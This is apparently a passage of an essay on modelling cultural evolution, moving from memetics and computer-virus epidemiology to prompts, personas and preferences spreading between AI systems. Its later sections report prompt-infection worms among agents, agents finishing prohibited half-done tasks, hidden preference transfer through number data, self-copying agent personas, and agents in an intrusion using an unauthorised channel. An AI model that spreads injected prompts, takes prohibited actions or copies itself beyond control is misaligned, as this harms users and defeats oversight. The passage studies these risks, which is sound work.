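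For vertical transmission, suppose that a fraction *p* of adults practise some custom, that couples form at random, and that all couples have equally many children. Children adopt the custom if both parents practise it and never do if neither does. If only the mother practises it, a child adopts it with probability b<sub>1</sub>, and if only the father does, with probability b<sub>2</sub>. The custom's share in the next generation is then

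p′ = p² + (b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>) p(1 − p) = p + (b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> − 1) p(1 − p)

The custom spreads if b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub> is greater than one, whether or not it benefits anyone. For example, if 70 percent of children follow a practising mother and 50 percent follow a practising father, the sum is 1.2, so the custom spreads.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson focused on biased copying in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Learners may judge each variant on its merits (direct bias), copy people who seem successful (indirect bias), or copy the majority (conformist bias).

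To derive an equation for direct bias, suppose that each learner observes two people at random. If both have the same variant, the learner adopts it. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the learner then chooses the more attractive variant with probability (1 + B)/2, where B measures the strength of the preference. Adding the two cases gives

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 + B)/2 = p + B p(1 − p)

Suppose B is 0.2 and the attractive variant starts at 10 percent. Its share after one generation is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.118. Its share after two generations is 0.118 + 0.2 × 0.118 × 0.882 ≈ 0.139.

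If conformist learners each observe three people and give extra weight to the majority, the equation becomes p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where D is the strength of the conformity. The last factor is negative when *p* is below one half, so conformity reduces the frequency of the less common variant.

| Type of copying | Starting share | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|
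| Direct bias, B = 0.2 | 10% | 11.8% | 13.9% |
| Conformist bias, D = 0.2 | 10% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Direct bias, B = 0.2 | 60% | 64.8% | 69.4% |
| Conformist bias, D = 0.2 | 60% | 61.0% | 62.0% |

The first row matches the earlier example of a program with a 20 percent fitness advantage, which also went from 10 percent of its population to about 11.8 percent in one generation. With two types and perfect copying, selection changes a type's share, p, by p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness, divided by average fitness. Direct bias replaces that relative difference with B, so a preference among learners has the same effect as a difference in survival or reproduction.

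For Blackmore, memetics differs from the tradition of Boyd and Richerson over what benefits from cultural evolution. In their view, culture is an adaptation that ultimately benefits genes, whereas she thinks memes evolve for their own benefit. The equation applies in either case, because we can calculate the spread of the attractive variant without knowing what gains from it.

### Ideas as infections

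People who learn from their peers do not have to wait for a new generation, so models of horizontal transmission often use continuous time. The simplest treats an idea as an infection that people can catch again after losing it. If I people out of N hold the idea, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − δI

Here β is the rate at which each holder would win converts if nobody else held the idea yet. The factor 1 − I/N is the fraction of people still available to convert, and δ is the rate at which holders drop the idea. While holders are few, their number grows at a rate of about β − δ, so the idea spreads only if β is greater than δ. Setting dI/dt to zero gives the equilibrium:

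I* = N(1 − δ/β)

In a town of 1,000 people, with a transmission rate β of 0.5 per year and a drop rate δ of 0.1 per year, the idea settles at 800 holders. Each year about 80 people drop it and 80 others take it up. If β were 0.08, below δ, the idea would disappear. The ratio β/δ is the reproduction number from the birth-death process, so an idea that starts with one holder has a probability δ/β of dying out by chance, which is 20 percent when β is 0.5.

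This equation can make Dawkins's argument about celibacy precise. He argued that a gene for celibacy would normally die out, but a meme for it could spread if priests pass it on to boys and marriage would leave them less time to do so. If a celibate priest recruits an average of 1.2 successors during his career, the meme has a reproduction number of 1.2 while there are few priests, even though he has no children. If only parents could pass on the custom, it would vanish in one generation.

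In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) fitted more elaborate equations of this kind to data on the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. They counted the physicists who had adopted the diagrams by going page by page through one leading journal in each of three countries, covering 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. A citation search would have been misleading, because some physicists cited the original papers without using the diagrams and others used the diagrams without citing the papers.

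They tried three models. The first divides physicists into those who might adopt the diagrams, those who use them and those who have given them up. The second replaces the last group with physicists who are still learning the method. The third also includes sceptics, who win converts of their own. All three let new physicists join the field. These are the average estimates of the reproduction number, which is the number of physicists that one user would convert if nobody else used the diagrams yet:

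| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning period | 6.8 | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| With a learning period | 23.2 | 105.4 | 55.9 |
| With a learning period and sceptics | 15.0 | 65.2 | 25.1 |

Japan comes first in every model, which fits the history. Japanese physicists had founded a group for particle theory with its own newsletter, and the country's universities were expanding quickly. In Moscow, the influential physicist Lev Landau refused to allow discussion of the diagrams in his seminar.

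Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the high values mainly to how long physicists kept using the diagrams, rather than to rapid persuasion. In the third model, American users at first made converts at an average rate of only about 0.5 per year, and they stopped using the diagrams at a rate of about 0.03 per year. This counts against Dawkins's guess that how long a single copy lasts hardly matters, at least for an idea that takes training to learn.

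The ranking is more secure than the numbers. Japan's estimate changes sixfold depending on the model. The third model fits best, but it has twelve adjustable quantities, including the starting numbers. In its best fit for the United States, six of the twelve are at or very near the limits the researchers set in advance. One of these is the rate at which physicists stop using the diagrams, 0.025 per year, which implies an average of 40 years of use. Six years of data cannot establish that, and the researchers caution that they could not estimate such long times with confidence.

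Some of the other estimates conflict with the historical record. The second model gives a learning period of five or six months in Japan, although most of the papers came from graduate students who had trained for years. The American and Japanese data also could not show whether users or sceptics would eventually prevail, so the researchers considered only solutions in which the diagrams had the higher reproduction number, because they already knew that physicists had adopted them. The researchers drew their parameters from observation but did not use them to forecast anything they had not already seen.

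### Are ideas copied at all?

These equations all count people who hold the same idea. The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that copying explains why their ideas are the same. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that one cultural item can cause another that closely resembles it without the second inheriting the resemblance from the first. For example, if you laugh because I laughed, you produce your own laugh rather than a copy of mine.

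Blackmore recounts Sperber's example of two drawings, a scribble and a slightly wonky five-pointed star. Each person in a chain copies the previous person's drawing. The scribble degenerates, but the star tends to get neater because people recognise it and draw the star they already know. Sperber uses the term "attractors" for the forms towards which such reconstructions drift. Morin (2016) makes the related point in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* that ideas spread mainly through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, which need not have the function of reproducing an idea faithfully.

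Dawkins draws the opposite conclusion from the star. He thinks people copy it more faithfully because they know the shape and can correct their errors. Boudry, the philosopher in the exchange over natural selection in AI, distinguishes between evoking something a person already has in mind and using what the person knows to decode something new. He counts only the second as replication. For example, a reader of a news report already knows nearly all the words but learns something new from their order.

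The equations can include attraction through the variation kernel. Suppose learners prefer a new version of a story, with B at 0.2 as before, but a fifth of those who adopt it end up remembering the old version. The new version's share falls from 10 percent to 0.8 × 11.8 = 9.4 percent after one generation and to 8.9 percent after two. The story gradually returns to its old form even though learners prefer the new one. The songs in Nettle's simulation also reverted when singers preferred complex songs but forgot the complicated parts.

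Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied to this criticism in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*. They accepted for the sake of argument that ideas are not discrete, that people transmit them inaccurately, and that learners reconstruct them. They used three models to show that selection among ideas can still work under these conditions.

In their first model, beliefs vary continuously, but strong attractors pull each one towards one of a few forms. The population soon behaves as though it contained only those forms, and the equation for biased copying again predicts which one wins. Although the attractors limit the available forms, even a weak preference among learners can determine which one wins.

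In the second model, a population can preserve a variant even if individuals copy it badly. Suppose that 80 percent of people have one of two variants and that learners mistake one variant for the other 10 percent of the time. If each learner copies one person, the common variant's share falls to about 53 percent after ten generations. If each learner observes three people and adopts the variant that most of them seem to have, its share rises and settles at about 94 percent. A digital organism with one parent has no such protection against copying errors.

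In their third model, populations can still accumulate improvements when beliefs are continuous and learners change much of what they hear. This counters the claim that cultural adaptation requires faithful replicators, but it does not show how strong attraction is in a real population. Where attraction is much stronger than learners' preferences, a researcher who leaves it out will forecast wrongly, as in the story above.

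Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) put the disagreement into a common framework in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* They define an evolutionary model as one that tracks how the frequencies of different types change. Selectional models are a special case of evolutionary models, and replicative models are a special case of selectional ones. They argue that work on cultural evolution has made progress with selectional models but has left out much of what learners contribute when they construct ideas.

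Their formal tool, the evolutionary causal matrix, is a table of how each type in one generation affects the frequency of each type in the next. The table of copies left by programs A and B in the quasispecies example is such a matrix. The large numbers are on the diagonal when copying is faithful, and in the rows of a few favoured types when there is attraction. The dispute over replicators can therefore be framed as a dispute about the entries of a single matrix, which researchers could in principle estimate.

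However, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that Claidière and colleagues use "attraction" to cover every kind of cultural change, whether its causes are psychological or outside the mind. Saying that a tradition changed through attraction therefore doesn't rule out any kind of change or cause.

### What became of memetics

The online *Journal of Memetics* began publishing in 1997. In *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002), Bruce Edmonds, one of its editors, set memetics researchers three tasks and warned that the field would become a footnote in the history of science unless it produced more than a way of thinking.

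Edmonds first asked for a conclusive case study. It would have to identify a physical copying mechanism with few errors, follow unbroken lineages long enough for adaptation to occur, and relate a meme's success to specific advantages. The numbers would also have to agree with population genetics, including Price's theorem, which is the easiest requirement to meet because the Price equation is an identity. Edmonds suggested studying nursery rhymes, which children learn by rote, or legal phrases, which lawyers copy exactly so that courts have no reason to reinterpret them.

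The second task was to develop a theory of when a memetic model is better than an ordinary one. If someone tells you that the 192 bus goes from Stockport to central Manchester, the information is valuable because it is true, and you would check the timetable rather than rely on a long chain of hearsay. A nursery rhyme may spread because it is easy to remember, even if other words would send a child to sleep just as well. Edmonds wanted a testable rule for distinguishing such cases.

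His third task was to produce a simulation in which believable individuals come to imitate one another, and what they imitate then evolves, without the programmer building in either process. The primordial soups of 2024 do not meet this challenge. Copying did arise in them from random code without anyone designing it, but they contained nothing like a person who decides whom to imitate.

The journal published its last issue in 2005. According to *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015), it closed because it received too few good submissions, and Edmonds's farewell article blamed the poverty of the analogy between genes and memes. Blackmore, who still thought the theory sound, wrote an essay called *Why is there still no science of memes?*

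Some researchers continued to use the idea. Blackmore describes work by Steije Hofhuis and Boudry on the European witch trials, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. They examined the mass trials in the German city of Trier and found no group that had benefited substantially, since the trials were expensive and even the persecutors suffered. They concluded that beliefs about witchcraft had evolved in ways that helped the beliefs themselves spread. Edmonds's second task concerned this kind of case, but a historical argument that nobody else benefited doesn't measure how fast the beliefs spread or how accurately people copied them.

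The equations in this section for vertical transmission and biased copying come from population genetics, and the contagion equation comes from epidemiology, so none of them originated in memetics. Richerson and Boyd, whose models are among the best developed, deny that cultural variants are replicators. The anthropologist Aunger notes that Dawkins meant only to give an example of a second replicator, not to found a field.

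Memetics contributed a decision about what to count. For example, a researcher who counts a priest's recruits instead of his children may predict that celibacy will spread rather than disappear. Edmonds imagined a theory that would compare a meme's effect on its own fitness with its effect on its host's fitness, but admitted he did not know what form it would take.

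## Do code, prompts and personas spread between machines as replicators?

A computer virus is easier to study than a meme because it is a definite piece of code whose copies anyone can compare with the original. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that alters other programs so that they include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The altered programs become viruses too, so an infection can travel wherever people share software. A virus can evolve as it spreads, but one that copies itself exactly also meets the definition.

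### Computer viruses and the epidemic threshold

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the same contagion equation that describes the spread of ideas to computer viruses. In their version, β is the rate at which an infected machine infects others, and δ is the rate at which users remove the virus. If β exceeds δ, the virus is above the epidemic threshold and should at first spread exponentially.

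In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White then studied virus incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, and they concluded that this was partly because many viruses were below the threshold. The simple equation fit the successful viruses less well, because these spread more slowly than exponentially and reached surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses.

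The equation assumes that any machine can infect any other, but Kephart and White attributed the slow spread to people exchanging software mostly locally. Starting from one machine, a virus that doubles every week reaches 1,024 machines in ten weeks and over a million in twenty. If the machines instead form a grid and each infects only its four neighbours, one step per week, the virus reaches 221 machines in ten weeks and 841 in twenty.

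The small number of infected machines is also hard to explain with the simple equation. A virus whose β is twice its δ should level off at half of all machines. To level off at 1 percent, it would need a β only about 1 percent larger than δ, and many viruses are unlikely to be that close to the threshold. More likely, the loss rate rises once people notice an infection. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, drew attention to centralised reporting and response within organisations, which would have this effect.

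Researchers later disagreed about whether real networks have a threshold. According to eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that even a weakly infectious virus would spread widely. Lloyd, who had reached a different result with May, replied that the physicists' model let a machine catch the same virus again and keep spreading it. The answer therefore depends partly on whether people protect a machine after cleaning it.

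### When contagion becomes evolution

These models follow a single virus that never changes. Suppose that a second version appears and that a machine can carry only one version at a time. If I<sub>1</sub> and I<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of machines with each version, out of N machines, then

dI<sub>1</sub>/dt = β<sub>1</sub>I<sub>1</sub>(1 − (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>2</sub>)/N) − δ<sub>1</sub>I<sub>1</sub>

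dI<sub>2</sub>/dt = β<sub>2</sub>I<sub>2</sub>(1 − (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>2</sub>)/N) − δ<sub>2</sub>I<sub>2</sub>

Suppose version 1 has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1 per week, and version 2 has a β of 0.3 and a δ of 0.05. While nearly all machines are clean, version 1 grows at 0.40 per week and version 2 at 0.25. But version 1 levels off once it has infected 80 percent of the machines. With the other 20 percent clean, version 2 can still grow at 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.01 per week, so it slowly replaces version 1. In this model, the version with the larger ratio β/δ (here 6 for version 2 and 5 for version 1) always replaces the other eventually, even if the other spreads faster at the start.

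To show that prompts or personas evolve, a researcher would need evidence that they spread and that versions have heritable differences in how well they spread. Those differences produce selection between versions. If copying also produces new versions, the equations need a variation kernel as well.

### Prompts that spread among agents

An AI agent acts on the text it reads, so a text can sometimes cause an agent to pass the same text to other agents. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two early demonstrations from 2024. *Agent Smith* spread an image through simulated populations of agents that met in pairs, and *Prompt Infection* spread text. If every agent meets one partner per round, the number of carriers can at most double each round, so growing from one carrier to a million takes at least 20 rounds.

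*AgentWorm* (2026) projects an outbreak among 40,000 agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and files. It assumes that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that 5 percent of infected agents recover per cycle. With one of the more compliant language models, 84 percent of attempted infections succeeded, so the first infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle. The projected outbreak is close to its peak after seven or eight cycles.

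Only the success rate in this calculation comes from tests. The curve also assumes that all agents are equally well connected. The simplest equation for computer viruses made the same assumption, and it predicted much faster spread than Kephart and White observed.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) instead estimates the reproduction number from simulated agents, by counting how many others each infected agent infects. It gives separate estimates for agents infected in the first 15 time steps and in the next 15, because the number falls as fewer uninfected agents remain. A few agents did most of the spreading, and the top three directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. In the longest chain, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to one seed, although the language model they ran on was among the less susceptible.

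The study describes how uneven the spread is by fitting a negative binomial distribution, whose parameter *k* is small when a few agents infect many others and most infect few or none. This unevenness affects whether an outbreak starts. For example, if infected agents infect two others on average and new hosts don't run short, a single seed dies out about 20 percent of the time when *k* is very large and about 81 percent of the time when *k* is 0.2. The outbreaks that do start at the lower *k* tend to be larger.

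The speed of the simulated outbreaks is harder to generalize. The median time between one infection and the next was ten steps for every language model, mainly because of how often the simulation gave agents a turn. Forecasting how fast an infection would spread among real agents would require data on their actual pattern of contact.

Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent will continue harmful work that another agent has begun. On ordinary tasks, agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 percent of cases. When the researchers gave them a half-finished task that was already heading towards a prohibited action, the rate was 40 to 95 percent, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked for the same action directly. This gives a probability of infection, but the experiment did not let the behaviour pass from agent to agent, so it did not test whether the behaviour would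 keep spreading.

Their model also includes "accidental mutation", meaning that an agent departs from its intended behaviour while its weights stay the same. This produces the first case and is not a copying error. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also studies contagion, and its reproduction numbers count infected agents, not competing versions of a text.

In real incidents, it can be hard to tell whether agents copied a behaviour from one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, found roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the gathering itself how the agents came to use the same board. They may have told one another through a hidden channel, received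 the same information at the start, or found the board independently. Sperber's objection to memetics applies here too, because similar behaviour in many agents is evidence of copying only if we can rule out a common cause.

### What happens when models retell a text?

In a transmission chain, each participant retells what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with six language models. They started from 20 texts written by people and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They repeated each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains of 50 steps.

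They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty, then fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Applying the line again predicts the score after another 50 retellings. If *s* is between −1 and 1, the scores approach a fixed point, *I*/(1 − *s*), which the researchers treat as the position of an attractor with strength 1 − *s*. They measured difficulty, for example, roughly in years of schooling. If *I* were 6 and *s* were 0.4, a text that needs 20 years of schooling would need 14 after 50 retellings and 11.6 after 100, gradually approaching 10.

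Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed point. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero and had the strongest attractors. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased the text and strongest when they continued it, so the original score lost its influence sooner when a model had more freedom. Over the generations, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

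Perez and colleagues fitted this equation and also checked that fixed points estimated from the first ten steps roughly matched the texts at step 50. But its "strength" measures how little a chain's starting point affects where it ends up, not how closely chains gather around the end point. With two of the models, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, positivity split into two clusters, which a straight line cannot describe because it has only one fixed point.

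Other studies describe the same process. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites work by Mohamed and colleagues in which repeated translation accumulated distortion at a rate that depended on the intermediate representation and the length of the chain. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats rewriting as a random process that moves from one sentence to another. The probabilities of those moves form a variation kernel whose types are sentences.

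However, a chain contains no selection, because each text has exactly one successor. All texts therefore have the same fitness, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and all of the change comes from the transmission term. To observe selection, the researchers would have to let models choose which of several texts to pass on.

Something closer to this happens when models learn from text that other models wrote. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed ten generations in five separate runs. The runs became more alike, as a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. Their language also moved towards regular word forms and fewer kinds of sentence. The runs converged more slowly when the researchers filtered the text for quality. Filtering is a form of selection, so here selection partly opposed attraction.

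*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) uses an epidemic model with two populations, AI models and the collections of text they learn from, which contaminate each other. Because "infected" means contaminated with synthetic text of any kind, the epidemic model can describe how contamination spreads but not which sentences or habits spread most.

### Can numbers carry a preference?

The transmission chains pass on visible text, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a preference can also pass between models through data that does not mention it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, then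 train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals, but it depended heavily on the details of training. They trained students with LoRA, a method that adds a small adapter instead of changing all the weights, and varied the adapter's rank, which sets its size. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. Students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

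The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50 percent of the time did so with the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them 13 percent of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour. Their evidence is strongest for open models, because OpenAI does not publish how it trains customers' versions of GPT-4o.

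In evolutionary terms, the preference is the trait and the numbers carry it. The percentages estimate heredity only over a single step and for particular settings. The student does not teach another model, so the procedure cannot show whether the preference would persist for ten generations or fade after two. It also does not show that a preference for wolves makes a model more likely to have students, so it demonstrates transmission but not selection.

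### Do personas replicate?

A persona is a character that a language model plays, with a name, opinions and a way of talking. Adele Lopez (2025) claimed in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, that some personas had begun to spread through their users. She looked by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Many users said they had "awakened" an AI, then posted its long texts about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Some published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas, or "spores", records that others could use to restore a particular persona.

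Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and they became less common in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired that model. She also tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona.

These are observations, though without a systematic count. She interprets the personas as agents with goals, and many of them as parasites on their users, but she considers it possible that the pattern arose by accident and happens to perpetuate itself.

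The timing fits a common cause at least as well as contagion. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's update of 27 March started the boom. If one update made GPT-4o produce these personas for many users at once, the number of cases would jump without anyone passing on a seed. She also reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, since users were upset to find elsewhere the insights they thought were their own, and this is evidence against copying. The seeds are better evidence of copying than the timing is, but nobody has estimated what fraction of personas came from one.

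A commenter on the post objected that the account could not predict which texts would spread without explaining how a text's content affects people's decisions to post it, and those decisions depend on what people believe about AI. Another commenter replied that the dynamics of replication are worth describing by themselves. The objection is sound if the aim is a forecast, because those decisions determine β.

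*Persona self replication experiment*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes a laboratory test of how faithfully a persona can be copied. The researchers took a persona prompt from Reddit and trained a version of GPT-4o to favour it. They had this model describe what a successor should preserve, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help produce 50 conversations based on that description. They trained an ordinary GPT-4o on these conversations, and did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different company.

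To judge the copies, the researchers showed the original model pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, and asked which one it had written.

| Other model | Times the original picked its own answer, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The original itself, with the persona prompt (control) | 26 |
| GPT-4o copy, with the prompt | 29 |
| Llama copy, with the prompt | 26 |
| GPT-4o copy, without the prompt | 49 |
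| Ordinary GPT-4o, with the prompt | 11 |

The original could not reliably tell itself from copies that had the prompt. But it also mistook an ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt for itself in 39 of 50 cases, so by this test the prompt alone was enough. With so few trials, a score of 29 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 72 percent. The result also depended on the wording of the question, since under an earlier version the original preferred the Llama copy's answers 74 percent of the time.

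The training had an effect that the prompt cannot explain. The researchers removed the prompt and asked models to rate seven descriptions of what they are, from −2 to +2. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the persona's description 1.08 points below the average of the other six, while the copy rated it 1.38 points above. For Llama, the difference rose only from +0.25 to +0.42. So a persona can pass into new weights, but it transfers less well between different models, and people ran every stage of the process.

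*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, describes agents that might not need people. An OpenClaw agent's character is stored in text files of about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a large model might fill a terabyte. An agent could therefore copy its files to another server and keep using a language model that someone else runs. The file sizes come from existing software, but the idea that such agents will spread out of control and evolve is conjecture. Eggsyntax supports it with an invented example and no equation.

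The copying could be exact, and the agent can edit its own files, so both heredity and variation are plausible. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its language model. If the company that runs the model replaces it, every agent that relies on it may behave differently, even with unchanged files. Eggsyntax acknowledges that "the fittest agents spread" is a tautology here. Turning it into a prediction would require measuring how particular lines in those files affect copying and loss.

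*Persona Parasitology*, another LessWrong post, comes closest to a test for evolution. It argues that the replicator is a pattern of information and the persona only a symptom of it, so a sincerely friendly persona could belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively. It predicts from the biology of parasites that patterns which depend on long private relationships will become milder, while those that spread through public posts or training data can do more harm and still spread. It also predicts that distinct strains will be visible by late 2026, and would count personas that still look much alike by then as evidence against strong selection.

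Distinct strains would not be conclusive evidence either, because different language models could produce different personas without any competition between patterns. A stronger test would use the seeds, which are dated public texts, so a researcher could trace which version came from which and count how often people repost each one.

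## Can selection produce a drive to persist and reproduce?

A text can spread between machines without any preference for being copied. Ray's first organism in Tierra reproduced because its code contained a copying loop, and if a mutation had broken the loop, the organism would not have looked for another way to reproduce. An agent with a drive, by contrast, chooses whichever available action best serves its inherited preference, so if one action stops working, it may try another.

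The two look the same in the growth equations, because both enter only as a copying rate and a loss rate. Selection can even favour persistence among things that do not reproduce. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, describes a simulation in which patterns form through random interactions and disappear after a limited time. When some patterns lasted longer than others, the population became concentrated on the long-lived ones, which took part in more of the later interactions. In a control where all patterns had the same lifetime, the population stayed more varied. None of these patterns had a drive, so a population full of long-lasting programs is not by itself evidence that any of them prefers to last.

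### Inheriting a sense of what is good

We can model a drive by letting organisms inherit a way of evaluating situations and learn how to act on it. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, evolution set the initial weights of each organism's action network and evaluation network. The evaluation network scored the organism's situation, and when the score improved, learning made the organism more likely to repeat what it had just done.

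No programmer told the organisms which situations were good. Organisms whose evaluations led them to learn harmful habits tended to leave fewer descendants, so selection acted on the evaluations through the behaviour they produced. Simulated populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the run than those that did only one.

The general problem is to find the reward function from which an agent learns the behaviour that gives the highest fitness. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) traces a formulation of this kind to 2009. The best reward function may change over time when every agent is learning, because each agent's environment keeps changing.

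Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, give a recent example with explicit equations. Simulated prey eat food, simulated predators eat prey, and each agent learns to maximise its own reward:

reward = w<sub>eat</sub> × food eaten + 0.01 w<sub>act</sub> × effort + 0.1 w<sub>prey</sub> × closeness of prey + 0.1 w<sub>pred</sub> × closeness of predators

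Closeness runs from 0, when nothing is in range, to 1 at contact. The four weights are the inherited preferences. For example, if a prey agent had a w<sub>eat</sub> of 10 and a w<sub>pred</sub> of −20, touching a predator would lower its reward by 2 units per step, so one item of food would make up for five such steps.

Offspring inherit their parent's weights with small random changes, but learn their behaviour from scratch. An agent dies if it runs out of energy. Its risk of dying by chance rises with age and falls with energy, while its chance of reproducing rises with energy. The model therefore specifies each step from inherited preferences to learned behaviour, and from behaviour to births and deaths.

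Kanagawa and Doya made five runs under their standard conditions, each lasting roughly 500 generations of prey. Both predators and prey evolved a liking for food. Prey often evolved a dislike of predators, but in two runs most prey evolved a liking for them, together with a strong liking for other prey. In another run the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in groups and one that fled from predators more readily. The lineage that fled more readily eventually became more numerous. Giving predators a wider reach made the evolved dislike stronger, but no fear evolved toward fixed pitfalls that drained energy without killing outright.

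Selection in this model produced preferences that help agents survive, but it could not have produced a preference for survival itself, because the researchers chose the formula's four terms and none of them refers to staying alive or having offspring. An agent also can't learn from its own death, so an aversion to lethal danger has to come from its ancestors' experience.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes adding the missing terms by hand. One proposed reward counts related genotypes still alive, and another adds a point for each birth and subtracts one for each death. Both are weighted by genetic similarity. Training agents on these rewards might show what a drive to persist or reproduce would lead to, but not whether selection would produce one.

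### Why not simply want descendants?

Economists have studied a similar process using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Güth and Peleg argue that genetically fixed behaviour may make sense for plants, but that more developed species face far too many different choices for behaviour itself to be the inherited trait.

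*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) traces the approach to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari and gives a general definition of stability. Suppose a population consists of residents with preferences *f* and mutants with preferences *g*. In an equilibrium, each individual chooses what is best by its own preferences, given what the others do. Then *f* is stable against *g* if, whenever the mutants are rare enough, the residents earn a strictly higher average material payoff than the mutants in every equilibrium.

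A preference for something other than material success is sometimes the most successful. Suppose two agents compete for a machine that lets the winner make four more copies. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser loses six copies, for an average of −1 copies each. If neither fights, they share the machine and gain two copies each. If only one fights, it gains all four. Agents that care only about copies fight two-thirds of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and gain an average of 0.67 copies each.

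A rare mutant that enjoys fighting, and always fights, would earn 4 in almost every encounter if others could see this preference, because their best response is to give way. Its advantage would shrink as mutants became common and had to fight one another. If preferences are hidden, the mutant earns 0.67, the same as everyone else. Alger and Weibull conclude that when individuals know one another's preferences, evolution destabilises pure material self-interest in virtually all games. Self-interest does better when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

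Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why selection would produce preferences for intermediate goals, such as eating, when only descendants count. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of success, meaning that it survives to reproduce, is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. The agent values success at 1 and may also get an inherited pleasure *y* from the act of accepting. If its estimate of *p* − *q* is δ, it accepts when

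y + δ > 0

The value of *y* that gives the highest fitness satisfies

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

In other words, when the agent is undecided between the two choices, they should on average be equally good for its chance of reproducing. If the agent judges its options correctly, the best *y* is zero. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, but one that makes systematic mistakes can do better with a taste that compensates for them.

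In one of their examples, the agent knows its chance of success if it eats, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always one third, but the agent is given a random number from 0 to 1 and believes that is its chance. Samuelson and Swinkels find that the best *y* is also one third. With no taste for eating, the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time. The inherited taste raises this to 52.5 percent, and an agent that knew the true odds would reach 55.6 percent.

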